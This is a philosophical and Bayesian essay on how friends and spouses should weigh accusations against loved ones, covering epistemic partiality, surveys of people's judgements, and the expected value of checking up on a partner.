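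The last column shows that Bayes' rule doesn't require this. Either the husband is having an affair and the sister-in-law is reliable, or he isn't and she keeps getting it wrong. The single calculation preserves this link between the affair and her reliability, but Olsson's equations lose it by revising the two estimates one after the other. Von Sydow and colleagues therefore call agents who follow the model naive Bayesians. With the same starting assumptions, the single calculation gives a likelihood ratio of n + 1 for a run of n reports, so every report counts against the husband, though each adds less than the one before. Both calculations also assume that each report is a new observation, but if the sister-in-law is repeating one sighting, her reports should count only once.

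In earlier simulations that von Sydow and colleagues summarise, isolated agents who revised their trust in their sources ended up with less accurate beliefs than agents who kept it fixed, even when the sources were good. In their newer simulations, fifty agents shared their opinions through a network. The agents who revised their trust got to the truth faster at first. But when the sources were right only 66% of the time, the fixed-trust agents later overtook them, because some networks had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view. The agents had no loyalties or wishes, so a family can divide over an in-law in this way without anyone reasoning from spite.

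Suppose two sisters hear the same two reports about their brother's wife, one favourable and one unfavourable, and each becomes surer of the opinion she already held. In Noor and Yang's model, different priors alone can't produce this, and the sisters must also disagree about how the reports came about, for example because each suspects a different informant of bias.

Von Sydow and colleagues contrast this with judging a source by outcomes, as a doctor judges a pregnancy test by who turns out to be pregnant. A wife can seldom do that for the claim that worries her, but she can do it for other things her sister-in-law has told her, such as who was leaving a job or which couple was about to separate, when later events showed whether her sister-in-law was right. That record doesn't depend on what the wife now thinks of her husband, though it may be a poor guide to claims about him if her sister-in-law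 has always disliked him.

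## Judging a friend who has been accused

A wife who barely reacts to her sister-in-law's warnings may simply distrust the source. But many people feel that a good friend or spouse should be slow to believe bad news even from a reliable source. Some philosophers agree, and think that friendship can require a person to think better of a friend than the evidence supports.

Epistemic partiality means forming more favourable beliefs about friends or loved ones than a neutral judge would. Hardly anyone doubts that people do this, but philosophers disagree about whether a good friend *ought* to, and about whether it breaks the rules of rational belief.

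### The case for partiality

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud developed the argument independently, Keller in 2004 and Stroud in 2006. In Stroud's main example, a third party tells you that your friend Sam slept with someone and never returned their calls, knowing this would break their heart. If Sam were a stranger, you would probably believe it. Stroud thinks a good friend will question the report more closely, look harder for a kinder interpretation, and end up with a different opinion of Sam. In *Epistemic Partiality*, a survey of the debate, Flowerree contrasts an acquaintance who concludes that Sam is an inconsiderate jerk with a friend who sees a good-hearted man with too much "fickle enthusiasm".

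Stroud gives two reasons why friendship would require this. Friendship rests partly on esteem for a friend's character, so losing that esteem would endanger the friendship. It is also a commitment, and someone committed to Sam doesn't reassess his merits every time she hears something about him.

In Keller's example, Rebecca is about to read her poems at a café and has invited her friend Eric, who didn't know that she wrote poetry. Eric is a regular there and knows that the poetry is usually bad. Keller holds that Eric should not believe beforehand that Rebecca's poems will probably be bad, although he would believe this about a stranger's. Acting encouragingly isn't enough, because people want a friend who is on their side, "not one who's good at faking it". *Friendship and belief* (Keller, 2009) opens with a scene from the sitcom *Friends* that makes the same point. Joey is driving to an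 acting job that he hopes will be his big break, and he plays a game in which his friend Chandler must answer questions without reflecting, so that the answers show what Chandler thinks rather than what he would tactfully say. Keller (2018), in *Belief for someone else's sake*, adds that friendship helps people cope with not being fully virtuous, so a friend's support may include regulating his own beliefs for the other's benefit.

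Neither philosopher wants friends to ignore the facts. Both allow that Eric may listen as sympathetically as he can and still conclude that the poems are no good, and that Sam's friend may have to accept that Sam behaved badly. The bias they defend is moderate, but they think it violates the ordinary standards of justified belief.

*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (Soter, 2025) describes a case with stronger evidence against the friend. Mateo's best friend Shelby may have cheated in her statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her inner arm, which now has an illegible smudge of ink on it. Her mark was much better than her earlier ones. She has cheated once before and lied about it at the time. She told the teaching assistant she had studied extra hard, but Mateo was too busy with his own exams to know whether she had. He thinks she probably cheated, but he also feels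 he owes it to her to believe she didn't.

### What a friend already knows

Working out what Sam's friend should believe without bias helps us judge whether she is biased. Suppose someone is nine times as likely to make this report about Sam if it is true as if it is false. A stranger who thinks about one man in five would behave like this starts at 20%. Sam's friend, who knows him well, starts at 2%. If both give the report the same weight, the stranger should end up 69% confident that Sam did it, and the friend about 16%.

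Much of what looks like partiality may therefore be ordinary updating from a strong prior. Discounting the evidence is different, as becomes clear when reports accumulate. The table shows the effect of further reports, each independent and equally strong. In the last column, a friend doesn't want to believe the accusation, so she treats each report as only three times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false.

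| Independent reports | Stranger | Friend who updates normally | Friend who discounts the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| One | 69% | 16% | 6% |
| Two | 95% | 62% | 16% |
| Three | over 99% | 94% | 36% |

After one report, an observer would have trouble telling the two friends apart. After three, the friend who updates normally is almost as suspicious of Sam as the stranger is, while the other still thinks Sam is probably innocent.

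To justify a prior of 2% rather than the stranger's 20%, the friend needs evidence about twelve times as likely if Sam didn't do this as if he did. Watching four of his earlier relationships end decently would be enough, if the four are independent and each decent ending is half as likely from a man who would behave as the report describes as from one who wouldn't. But she may have learned about those endings mainly from Sam. She also knows how he treats his friends, but that is a weaker guide to how he treats people he has slept with once. If her prior should have been 8%, she should raise it to 44% after the report.

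Knowing someone well can also give you more reason to think they are guilty. Suppose that 3% of students would cheat in an exam like Shelby's, but 10% of those who have cheated before would. If the sighting, the smudge and the improved mark are together twelve times as likely if she cheated as if she didn't, a classmate who doesn't know her history should be 27% confident that she did. Mateo should be 57% confident because, as her friend, he knows she has cheated before.

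Stroud anticipated the reply that friends have more evidence. Croce and Jope explain in *Understanding Friendship* that she thinks this can't account for everything good friends do, because they also seize on anything that might discredit the report and hold back from conclusions that an impartial person would draw. According to Flowerree, to show that friendship conflicts with rational belief, Stroud needs a friend and a stranger in identical situations who ought to believe different things. Critics reply that her examples don't supply them, because Sam's friend and the stranger are in different situations from the start.

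### What the calculation leaves over

Even if a loyal friend and a stranger have the same priors, the friend may search harder for an innocent explanation, require more confidence before she believes the accusation outright, or lower her credence in it because Sam is her friend. The Bayesian norms apply very differently to these three responses.

The norms govern how to respond to evidence but say very little about which evidence to look for, so the friend may make extra enquiries on Sam's behalf, though the norms restrict what she can conclude from them. Suppose her credence that Sam did it is 16% when she starts asking around. If he is innocent, there is a 50% chance that she will learn something that clears him, for example that he was in hospital without his phone. If he is guilty, there is a 5% chance that she will hear something equally convincing. If she finds such an explanation,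 her credence should fall to about 2%. If she finds nothing, it should rise to about 26%, and staying at 16% would mean counting the search only when it favours him.

Bias in thinking up explanations is harder to detect. Like the host who realised that her friend might be ill, Sam's friend may become less confident that he did it when she realises he might have lost his phone. But if she tries to think only of innocent explanations, she will miss others, such as that he has done this several times and never mentioned it. Checking her beliefs against the probability laws won't reveal this bias, but she can correct for it by spending as much time looking for explanations she wouldn't like as for ones she would.

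The norms also leave open how confident she must be before she believes something outright. A friend and a stranger may both be 92% sure that Sam did it but set different thresholds, so that the stranger believes it and the friend suspends judgement. Neither has violated probabilism or conditionalization as long as both credences stay at 92%.

Conditionalization forbids Sam's friend from lowering her credence in his guilt out of loyalty. Her prior of 2% already reflects what she knows about his character. If the report should raise it to 16% and she settles on 5% out of loyalty, she has treated the friendship as evidence about what he did, and it isn't. A radical subjective Bayesian, however, would let her start at 0.5% purely out of loyalty, and the same report would then raise her credence only to about 4%. On a stricter view, priors should reflect what she knows, so choosing the lower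 prior out of loyalty would be the same mistake made earlier.

### What people think friends are owed

Much of the case for partiality depends on the feeling that a good friend would believe better of Sam. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) tests whether ordinary people share that feeling. Its design distinguishes the last two possibilities: requiring less evidence for the kinder belief, and holding that belief against the evidence.

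In their first study, 839 American adults each read one of six stories. In the friendship story, Adam learns that the police at his childhood friend John's college have found cocaine in John's room. John tells Adam that it isn't his and asks for someone on his side. Adam then hears that John has no roommate, has been seen with drug dealers and has been missing classes. Participants estimated what a perfectly detached computer would conclude from everything in Adam's mind, and gave the range of estimates that the evidence could support. Then they said what Adam *ought* to believe. The table gives the results for the three stories about friends and spouses.

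| Favourable belief | Detached estimate | What the person ought to believe | Participants who went beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is innocent of drug possession | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| A husband will survive his cancer | 24% | 36% | 23% |
| A newly married couple will not divorce | 49% | 68% | 33% |

The last column gives the share of participants who said the person ought to hold a belief outside the range that the same participants said the evidence allowed.

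On average, participants thought Adam should believe better of John than the evidence suggested, but only by five percentage points. Fewer than one in ten thought he should go further than the evidence could justify. Although Adam and the computer had the same information, the most favourable estimate participants allowed averaged 67% for Adam and 58% for the computer. These results fit better with a lower standard of evidence for kind beliefs than with belief against the evidence.

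The gaps were larger in the stories about cancer and marriage, where optimism might do some good, than in the story about Adam, whose opinion can't change what was in John's room. The gap in Adam's case was still statistically reliable, so people don't endorse favourable beliefs only when they are useful. But the support for Stroud's view is weakest in the story most like her own.

In the second study, 1,021 people judged pairs of characters who had already made up their minds. In one story, Adam tells everything he knows to Jasmine, who is no longer close to John, and both reach the same belief. Adam has an obligation of loyalty, while Jasmine just dislikes the thought of anyone being involved in drugs. Participants rated how justified and permissible each belief was on a scale from 1 to 7. Across four such stories, the favourable belief scored 5.02 when held by the character with the obligation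 and 4.34 when held by the other. The belief that fitted the evidence scored 5.04 and 5.30. Participants therefore found the two beliefs about equally acceptable in someone close, but clearly preferred the one that fitted the evidence in someone more distant.

Because participants might have thought that the closer person secretly knew more, Cusimano and Lombrozo ran a third study about a newlywed, Brian, and his old friend Patrick, who both learn that 70% of couples like Brian and his wife divorce within five years. Of the 233 participants, the researchers kept the 142 who judged that both men had nearly the same evidence. These people rated Brian as more justified in believing that there was no chance of divorce (5.24) than in believing that the chance was 70% (4.05). For Patrick, the ratings were almost equal. Before the exclusions, participants on average thought that Brian's evidence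 pointed to a lower risk of divorce than Patrick's, although the story stressed that Patrick knew everything Brian did. People seem to find it hard to imagine that intimacy adds nothing to what someone knows.

These studies asked people about characters in stories, whereas *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) asked participants about their own beliefs, on subjects such as God, free will and genetically modified food. In two surveys, of 122 and 225 adults, participants believed a claim that they thought their evidence didn't favour 17% of the time overall. This rose to 43% for the claims they thought it most morally valuable to believe, and they generally felt justified. In an experiment with 1,070 people, those who read that a study had found racial differences in tipping judged the study more harshly than those who read only about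 its methods and aims. They admitted that moral considerations had influenced them, and 74% of all participants thought that such considerations had influenced them by the right amount.

None of these questions was about a friend or spouse. But if the pattern carries over, telling Sam's friend that she is biased may not change her mind, because she may already know it and approve. A survey can't settle whether she is right to approve.

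### Whether a good friend would want to be biased

Evidentialism is the view that only evidence bearing on a belief's truth can justify it. Its simplest answer to Stroud and Keller is that friendship affects how Sam's friend should act but not what she should believe. Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff argue that there are no practical reasons for belief, so friendship can't provide any. One reason to think so is that people can't believe things at will. If someone offered Mateo a thousand dollars to believe that Shelby is innocent, he might say she is, but he couldn't simply start believing it. It is hard to see how he could owe her a belief he can't choose to hold.

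A person can influence her beliefs indirectly, by choosing whom to talk to and what to dwell on, but she can't be sure what she will end up believing. A friend who sets out to convince herself that Sam is innocent will succeed only if she forgets that this was her aim.

Other evidentialists reply that biased belief would make someone a worse friend. Kawall (2013), in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, points out that a person who always finds a kind interpretation will overlook signs of trouble, saying, for example, that Doyle enjoys a drink or two but surely has things under control. She may encourage a friend to take on something he is bound to fail at, or rely on a loyalty he doesn't have. People also value forgiveness and acceptance in their closest friends, and both require noticing that there is something to forgive. On this view, Eric may sadly expect Rebecca's poems to be bad while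 hoping that they won't be. Rebecca could complain if he hoped she would fail or didn't listen properly, but not about his low expectations.

Kawall also doubts that a biased good opinion is worth much to the person who receives it. If you learned that your friend would have admired your poetry regardless of its quality, the admiration would no longer reassure you. Friendship does not need a bias that affects only trivial matters, and if the bias holds the friendship together, your friend loves a partly imaginary version of you. Stroud had replied that the friendship could still rest on merits the friend saw clearly at the beginning. Kawall answers that the esteem no longer rests on those merits to the extent that bias now sustains it.

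Stroud also cites research in which couples who idealised each other were happier. The research measured idealisation against each partner's self-rating, which can be wrong, as Tom's could. Kawall gives the example of a talented woman whose abusive husband has destroyed her confidence. By that measure, a friend who sees her accurately would count as having an illusion about her.

Mason, in *The Epistemic Demands of Friendship*, goes further and questions the assumption behind the whole dispute that friendship and evidence set separate standards. Keller compares them to taste and nutrition, since the tastiest diet might happen to be healthy but nothing guarantees it. Mason replies that the comparison fails if knowing a friend is part of being one. She draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom love involves seeing the other person truly. On this view, someone who gets Sam badly wrong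 falls short as a friend, so no norm of friendship could require that mistake. Katherine Dormandy argues similarly that love seeks the truth about the person loved. Crawford (2019), in *Believing the best*, rejects the usual evidentialist reply but reaches the related conclusion that good friends form attitudes in response to features of the friend that appear to warrant them.

All these arguments work well against a general habit of flattery, but less well when the evidence happens to incriminate an innocent person. Suppose Shelby really did study hard, but Mateo reasons correctly from the evidence and concludes that she probably cheated. By Mason's standard he has failed to see his friend as she is, yet he made no mistake, and he had no way to learn the truth about her except through the evidence that misled him. Shelby loses his good opinion just when she needs it, though she has done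 nothing to deserve this.

The evidentialist has to answer that any habit of belief that would protect Shelby if innocent would also protect Shelby if guilty, and Mateo can't tell which is the case. Croce and Jope similarly argue that Stroud and Keller show at most that people should think well of their friends when the good opinion is true. Mateo can't follow that advice without first knowing whether his good opinion of Shelby is true.

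### The friend's own word

Sanford Goldberg tries to explain the appearance of partiality without giving up evidentialism. If Sam values the friendship, he has a reason not to endanger it by lying. His friend knows this, so when he tells her that he didn't do it, she has better evidence than a stranger would have from the same words. She also has a practical reason to reopen the question, because refusing to believe him if he were telling the truth would damage a valuable friendship. *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt* describes the exchange from Sam's side. A person who tells a friend that he is innocent hopes for comfort, but he also wants the friend to learn what really happened.

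Suppose Sam would deny the story 99% of the time if it were false. If he would lie to this friend only half the time when it was true, his denial should lower her credence from 16% to about 8%. If he would lie 90% of the time, it should fall only to 14%. Goldberg's argument supports the lower figure. But the same friendship gives a guilty Sam a reason to lie, since he would lose more if she learned the truth than if a stranger did. It isn't obvious which motive is stronger, and it probably varies between friends. Shelby's earlier lie about cheating is a reason for caution.

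In some cases, no testimony from the friend could help. Rebecca can't settle for Eric how good her poems are by telling him, and a friend about to enter rehab for the fourth time can promise to succeed without knowing that he will. Soter sets aside the friend's testimony in Mateo's case for this reason. Goldberg's answer therefore explains some friendships well, and why it can be reasonable to believe a denial that doesn't convince outsiders, but it can't remove the conflict in every case.

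### Trust in place of belief

Katherine Hawley suggests that friendship calls for trust, and that trust involves a commitment to the person, which is different from having a favourable belief about them. Sam's friend can treat him differently from a stranger by continuing to confide in him, lend him money and rely on his promises, without believing anything against the evidence.

This fits how people often behave after a friend lets them down: they stay friends without changing their view of what happened. It fits less well when the question is whether Sam did it, because no commitment his friend makes can change the answer. She can trust him to behave well in future, but if she thinks it 69% likely that he ignored the calls, it is hard to say what she would be trusting him about when he denies it. Sam may also want her to believe him, and if her trust leaves her opinion unchanged, he may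 see it as a polite way of calling him a liar.

### Several reasonable answers to the same evidence

Zach Quanbeck and Alex Worsnip reconcile friendship with rational belief by using permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow more than one rational attitude. If the report leaves it reasonable either to believe that Sam did it or to suspend judgement, his friend may suspend judgement because he is her friend. Friendship then breaks the tie without having to overrule the evidence. Hawley makes the related point that critics who say a friend must be irrational if she wouldn't have believed the same of a stranger are assuming that the evidence permits only one answer.

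In Bayesian terms, permissivism gives Sam's friend some freedom over her prior. Suppose that what she knows about him would justify any prior from 2% to 10%. After the report, anything from 16% to 50% would be reasonable, and loyalty might lead her to the lower end. After three independent reports, the range would be 94% to 99%, so permissivism can't justify a favourable belief about a friend whom three people have accused. Soter makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a defender of partiality can always add evidence to the example until no reasonable range includes the favourable belief.

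Croce and Jope raise a different objection, that choosing the kinder standard because the person is a friend is motivated reasoning, which is a paradigm of irrationality even if each standard would be acceptable by itself. The timing of the choice seems to matter. If Sam's friend has always tended to expect the best of people, and her prior reflects that, she is applying the same policy to everyone. If she hears the report, sees that the middle of the range would be uncomfortable and then moves to the bottom of it, she has chosen her prior for the result it gives. She ends up at 16% in either case, so nobody could tell from the number whether she reasoned well.

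### Raising the bar when the stakes are high

Moral encroachment is the view that what is morally at stake affects how much evidence a belief needs. If believing a false accusation against Sam would wrong him or ruin the friendship, his friend needs more evidence than a stranger does to be justified in believing the accusation. On this view, friendship does not conflict with rational belief, because the friendship helps determine how much evidence rational belief requires.

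Kawall gives the example of Claire, who has a severe peanut allergy. When a baker says that a cake contains no peanuts, her friend is satisfied, but Claire asks about the machinery and past contamination. It isn't irrational for her to want more evidence than other people would need. Kawall thinks that people may be careful in the same way about damaging claims about a friend.

Kawall also offers a version that doesn't require the standard to change with the stakes. Suppose that a belief needs a justification of at least 0.90 to count as knowledge, and that refusing to believe becomes unreasonable at 0.98. A stranger might believe the report about Sam at 0.90 and a friend might wait for 0.95, and both would be within the permitted range. Stroud objected that a friend's extra care always runs in one direction, and Kawall replies that Claire's does too.

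At most, the comparison supports a higher threshold for belief, not a lower estimate of how likely Sam is to be guilty. Claire can be 99% sure that the cake is safe and still refuse to eat it, because the remaining 1% could kill her. Her allergy changes what she should do, and perhaps what she should take for granted, but not how likely the cake is to contain peanuts. Similarly, a higher threshold lets Sam's friend withhold belief at 92%, but she is still 92% sure that he did it. Sam might not be comforted to hear that she was suspending judgement if he knew how sure she was.

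Catherine Rioux argues against using encroachment to remove the conflict, and defends the view that friendship really can make us epistemically worse off. She thinks friendship can call for disbelieving in a friend's guilt as well as suspending judgement. Encroachment can't explain the disbelief, because requiring more evidence for "Sam did it" can stop his friend believing it but can't give her a reason to believe that he didn't. The stakes may also raise the evidence she needs to believe him innocent, since if the person Sam slept with is telling the truth, that belief wrongs that person. Moral encroachment, applied evenly, might leave the friend unable to believe either side.

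### Acting on something other than what one believes

Soter proposes that friends in such cases owe each other acceptance, which means reasoning and acting on a claim without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer who thinks her client is guilty can still plan the whole case on the assumption that he is innocent. Similarly, Mateo would still think the evidence points to Shelby's guilt, but he would not let that assessment guide him.

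Soter compares this to controlling an emotion. A parent may be rightly angry with a child and still keep the anger out of what they say, plan and dwell on. Mateo would defend Shelby to others and give her an important part in their next group project. He would also avoid working out what the cheating will do to her grade, going over the last time it happened, or brooding on why she didn't answer his messages about studying. This takes continuing effort, and when he is tired, busy or drunk he may slip and say something that reveals what he really thinks. Suppressing emotions for a long time can cause stress and anxiety, and Soter expects that acceptance may have similar effects, though nobody has tested this.

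The proposal is unobjectionable in Bayesian terms, at least at first, because Mateo keeps his credence at 57% and changes only what he does with it. Acceptance, unlike belief, can change to suit the occasion, so he can go back to relying on that figure when Shelby needs frank advice. He couldn't do that if he had talked himself into believing her innocent.

One might object that this is the pretence Keller complained about. Soter answers that pretence concerns only outward behaviour, while acceptance extends to what Mateo attends to and how he reasons in private. He could even tell Shelby that the evidence looks bad but that he won't let it shape how he treats her. That is an attractive thing for a friend to say, but Shelby might still want him to believe she is innocent, not just accept it. Soter grants that acceptance may not satisfy someone who holds that friends owe each other belief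 itself, and argues only that if friendship and evidence conflict, acceptance is the best response.

Avoiding unfavourable facts can also distort Mateo's credence. If he does it for long enough, he will notice fewer of them, and his opinion of Shelby will drift upwards. Soter concedes this and points out that the resulting mistakes will be the ones that partial friends prefer to make. Mateo can limit the drift by remembering that he has been avoiding such facts. If he has heard nothing against Shelby for six months but has changed the subject whenever her name came up, that silence is hardly evidence in her favour.

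### The person who made the accusation

In most of the examples so far, nobody else has as much at stake as the friend. If Shelby cheated, each of her classmates is harmed only a little. Soter considers an accusation of sexual assault instead. Someone who accepts a friend's innocence and defends him to others may be a good friend to him while doing serious moral harm to the victim. In such a case, justice to the victim may outweigh loyalty to the friend.

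Suppose a woman says that Sam assaulted her, in circumstances where she couldn't have been mistaken about what happened. Anyone who is 84% confident that he didn't do it must be equally confident that her account is false. If Sam's friend reached that figure from what she knows of him and from how often such accusations turn out to be false, she has made a judgement about the evidence, though she could be wrong. But if she moved from 60% to 84% out of loyalty, she has also become 24 points more confident that the woman's account is false, and has no evidence for that either.

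Warman (2019), in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship*, raises the possibility that people should also show epistemic partiality towards victims of sexual or racial discrimination or violence. Friendship with the accuser may create a similar pull. In one of Soter's examples, a person's friend accuses someone she likes, and she feels she owes it to her friend to believe the accusation despite her doubts. Someone close to both people would then owe each of them a more favourable belief than the evidence supports. If the evidence makes it 50% likely that Sam did it, she can't both lower her estimate to 40% for his sake and raise it to 60% for the accuser's.

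She faces no such contradiction if what she owes them is support. She can visit Sam and the woman, listen to them and help each find a lawyer without telling anyone that he is guilty or that she is lying.

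## Deciding whether to check on someone

Someone close to both Sam and the woman who accused him may be able to support them without deciding what happened. But a wife who suspects her husband often has to make a decision, such as whether to stay with him, and she could find out more first. She might read his messages, ask a colleague where he was on Thursday or hire a detective. Gathering evidence before a big decision seems sensible, yet many people think investigating a spouse is a kind of betrayal.

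### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a result that Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, paraphrase as "look before you leap if looking is free." It applies to a person who updates by conditionalization and picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the option's possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For her, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of her choice.

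Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. Torsell (2024) traces several earlier answers in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

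The proof compares two ways of choosing. If the wife decides now, she has to pick one option and accept how it turns out whatever the evidence would have been. If she looks first, she can pick the best option for each result separately. Ahmed and Salow compare this to giving each American state the tax system that suits it best, instead of imposing one system on the whole country. In symbols, with E for a possible result, a for an option and V(a | E) for the option's expected value once she has learned E:

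Σ P(E) × max V(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × V(a | E)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she can still do whatever she would have done without looking. The two sides are equal if the same option is best whatever she learns, and then looking gains her nothing.

Suppose the wife is 20% confident that her husband is having an affair. Staying is worth 10 to her if he is faithful and −10 if he isn't, and leaving is worth 0. Staying without checking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so on her present evidence she should stay. If checking were certain to reveal the truth and had no drawbacks, she would stay if he were faithful and leave if he weren't, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The gain of 2 comes entirely from the 20% chance that he is unfaithful, in which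 case she would leave instead of staying.

Real checks seldom give certainty. With these values, she should leave only if she is more than 50% confident of an affair. Since she starts at 20%, that takes evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4. Watching her husband's face while he denies it has a ratio of about 1.2, so it would not change her decision. Suppose that 70% of unfaithful husbands and 10% of faithful ones have messages that look incriminating. If she read his messages and found any like that, her credence would rise to 64% and she would leave; otherwise it would fall to 8% and she would stay. The expected value of reading the messages is 6.6, a gain of only 0.6 over not checking. The evidence would miss some affairs, and there is an 8% chance that it would lead her to leave a faithful husband.

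### When looking is not free

Now suppose checking damages the marriage. If her husband is faithful and she stays, the marriage is worth 7 instead of 10, because he knows she investigated him. Finding out for certain is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is less than the 6 she would get by staying without checking.

| Credence in an affair | Best choice without checking | Free certainty | Certainty at a cost of 3 in trust |
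|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.2 (stay) | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 6 (stay) | 8 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 2 (stay) | 6 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 0 (leave) | 4 | 2.8 |

Given this loss, checking is worthwhile only if her credence is above about 23%. At 20%, she should accept a loss of up to 2.5 for certainty, but only about 0.8 for reading his messages, because they give her less information.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which is about free evidence. Ahmed and Salow stress that evidence is free only if getting it involves nothing the person considers a cost, including time and lost opportunities. Unlike a blood sample that a doctor tests a second time, people mind being investigated, so the theorem's condition often fails in personal relationships.

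If the wife is careful and there is only an even chance that her husband will find out, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and checking is worth 6.8, so by this calculation she should snoop discreetly. That leaves out the strain of hiding what she did, and perhaps what she learned. If she dislikes deceiving him, she can subtract something for that too. But many people would say that she should leave his messages alone because they are his, even if deceiving him doesn't bother her, and expected value captures that sort of reason badly.

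Good's proof also assumes that learning something doesn't change the value of the options. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel, but reading a plot summary first would spoil its suspense. The summary is free, yet reading it leaves her worse off. A wife who reads her husband's messages and discovers the surprise party he is planning for her fiftieth birthday is in the same position. One could keep the theorem by counting the lost surprise as a cost, but the wife couldn't have foreseen that cost.

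Schwarz also points out that the proof assumes a person will respond rationally to what she learns. Suppose an ambiguous message would turn up for 50% of unfaithful husbands and 20% of faithful ones. Finding one should raise the wife's credence that her husband is unfaithful only from 20% to 38%, so she should still stay. If she knows that she would panic and leave, reading the messages is worth 5.4 to her, less than the 6 she has now, even if nobody finds out that she read them. A jealous person who knows her own habits can therefore have a good reason not to look.

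Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can mislead even someone who responds to it rationally, if she can't tell exactly what she has seen. Their example is an unmarked clock whose hand points to one of sixty positions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance tells you the position only to within one place either way. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become 67% confident that the number is even, when it is odd. The reverse happens with even numbers, so anyone who bets on odd or even after a glance will bet wrongly. People's moods are also hard to read exactly, but the example depends on a question whose answer changes from each position to the next, and whether a husband is faithful isn't obviously that kind of question.

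### How much snooping costs

The cost of 3 is invented, and research gives little help in finding a real figure. Ivan Beschastnikh, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues surveyed more than 100 people online in Europe, Canada and the United States. They asked about a time when the respondents had gone through the phone of someone close to them, or when someone they knew had gone through theirs. According to IFLScience, 45% of those who gave accounts said the relationship eventually ended and 55% said it survived. The accounts included friendships as well as romances.

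In UBC News' *Combing through someone's phone could lead to end of relationship* (2019), Beschastnikh gives the main reasons relationships ended after one person snooped through the other's phone. Some phone owners felt betrayed. Other relationships were already in trouble, and some had never mattered much, as when one work friend stole valuable contact details from another. The relationships that survived were mostly solid. Some victims explained the snooping away as a sign that they should reassure their partner.

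The study doesn't show whether snooping causes break-ups. Trouble in a relationship leads people both to snoop and to break up, so many of the relationships that ended might have ended anyway. To estimate the effect of snooping, one would need to compare these relationships with equally troubled ones in which nobody snooped, and the survey had no such group. People may also be more likely to remember and report incidents that ended badly. Following couples over time would at least show whether the trouble or the snooping came first, though suspicion could still cause both the snooping and the break-up.

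Even a reliable estimate of how often snooping ends relationships wouldn't supply the missing figure. If a wife reads her husband's messages, learns of an affair and leaves, she is better off by her own values. The harm in the example is to faithful couples who stay together afterwards. The victims' explanations in the study are more useful here, and they suggest that this harm varies a great deal. A secure couple may laugh the incident off, but they also have the least reason to check. A couple in trouble would learn more from checking, but it would probably also do them more harm.

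### Whether trust rules out checking

Some philosophers would say that checking on someone can itself be a way of not trusting them, and not only a cause of lost trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trusting as accepting some vulnerability to another person. Monitoring can reduce that vulnerability, but perhaps past a certain threshold, the more a person monitors, the less she trusts. On this view, a wife who has a detective follow her husband has already stopped trusting him about whatever she is checking, even if the detective finds nothing and her husband never learns of it.

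In *Trust and Belief*, Keren (2014) gives the example of a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till. If she turns on the security camera before she goes out, she doesn't really trust him, even if she believes he is honest and uses the camera only as a precaution. Her reasons matter as well as her actions. If she wants the recording to train new staff, turning on the camera isn't an insult. If she meant to turn it on but forgot because she was nervous, leaving it off doesn't show trust. Keren concludes that trusting someone means seeing oneself as having a reason *not* to act on the usual reasons for taking precautions.

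Judith Baker went further in *Trust and Rationality* (1987), which Keren discusses. She argued that someone who trusts a friend to distribute money to the needy will tend to disbelieve an accusation that the friend embezzled it, and that this disbelief won't come from weighing the evidence for the friend's honesty against the evidence for the theft. Baker thought this should make philosophers reconsider what makes a belief rational. Others have concluded that trust isn't a belief, but something closer to an emotion or a readiness to rely on someone. Annette Baier observed that trust may not survive an examination of its grounds, even when those grounds were good.

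Keren replies that trust resists evidence because of a belief that itself depends on evidence. The shop owner sees a reason to leave the camera off because she believes that her employee is honest and will respond well to her dependence on him. If she lost that belief, she would lose the reason. Keren tests this with the case of an officer who orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a certain private. The sergeant may obey and take no precautions, but he doesn't trust the private, because his reason is the order and not anything he believes about the man. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, grants that trusting someone can be useful, for instance to avoid hurting their feelings. But on her view, the more we doubt someone's trustworthiness, the less we trust them, however useful trust would be.

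Parents who leave an unreliable teenager in charge of the house, hoping to make her more responsible, are a hard case for this reply. Keren answers that trust and belief both come in degrees. The parents probably believe that their daughter has some goodwill and will respond to being relied on. If they don't believe even that, they may only be acting as if they trust her.

If trust rests on a good record, expected value can explain much of why trusting people don't check. If checking had no downside, certainty could add at most 2 units of expected value for a wife who gives her suspicion a 20% probability, but at most 0.05 for one who gives it 0.5%. Almost any downside, including the bother of looking, outweighs a gain that small.

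Checking on someone can also make their later behaviour weaker evidence of whether they are trustworthy. Suppose that any theft would show up in a shop's accounts, and that a dishonest employee would steal in half of all months if unwatched, but in only 5% of months with a camera on. A month without theft then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the employee's honesty if the camera is off, but only 1.05 if it is on. The owner can learn how the employee behaves unwatched only by leaving the camera off. Trust does not always produce better evidence, though. If a wife would have missed the signs of an affair, years without noticing any are only weak evidence that her spouse has been faithful.

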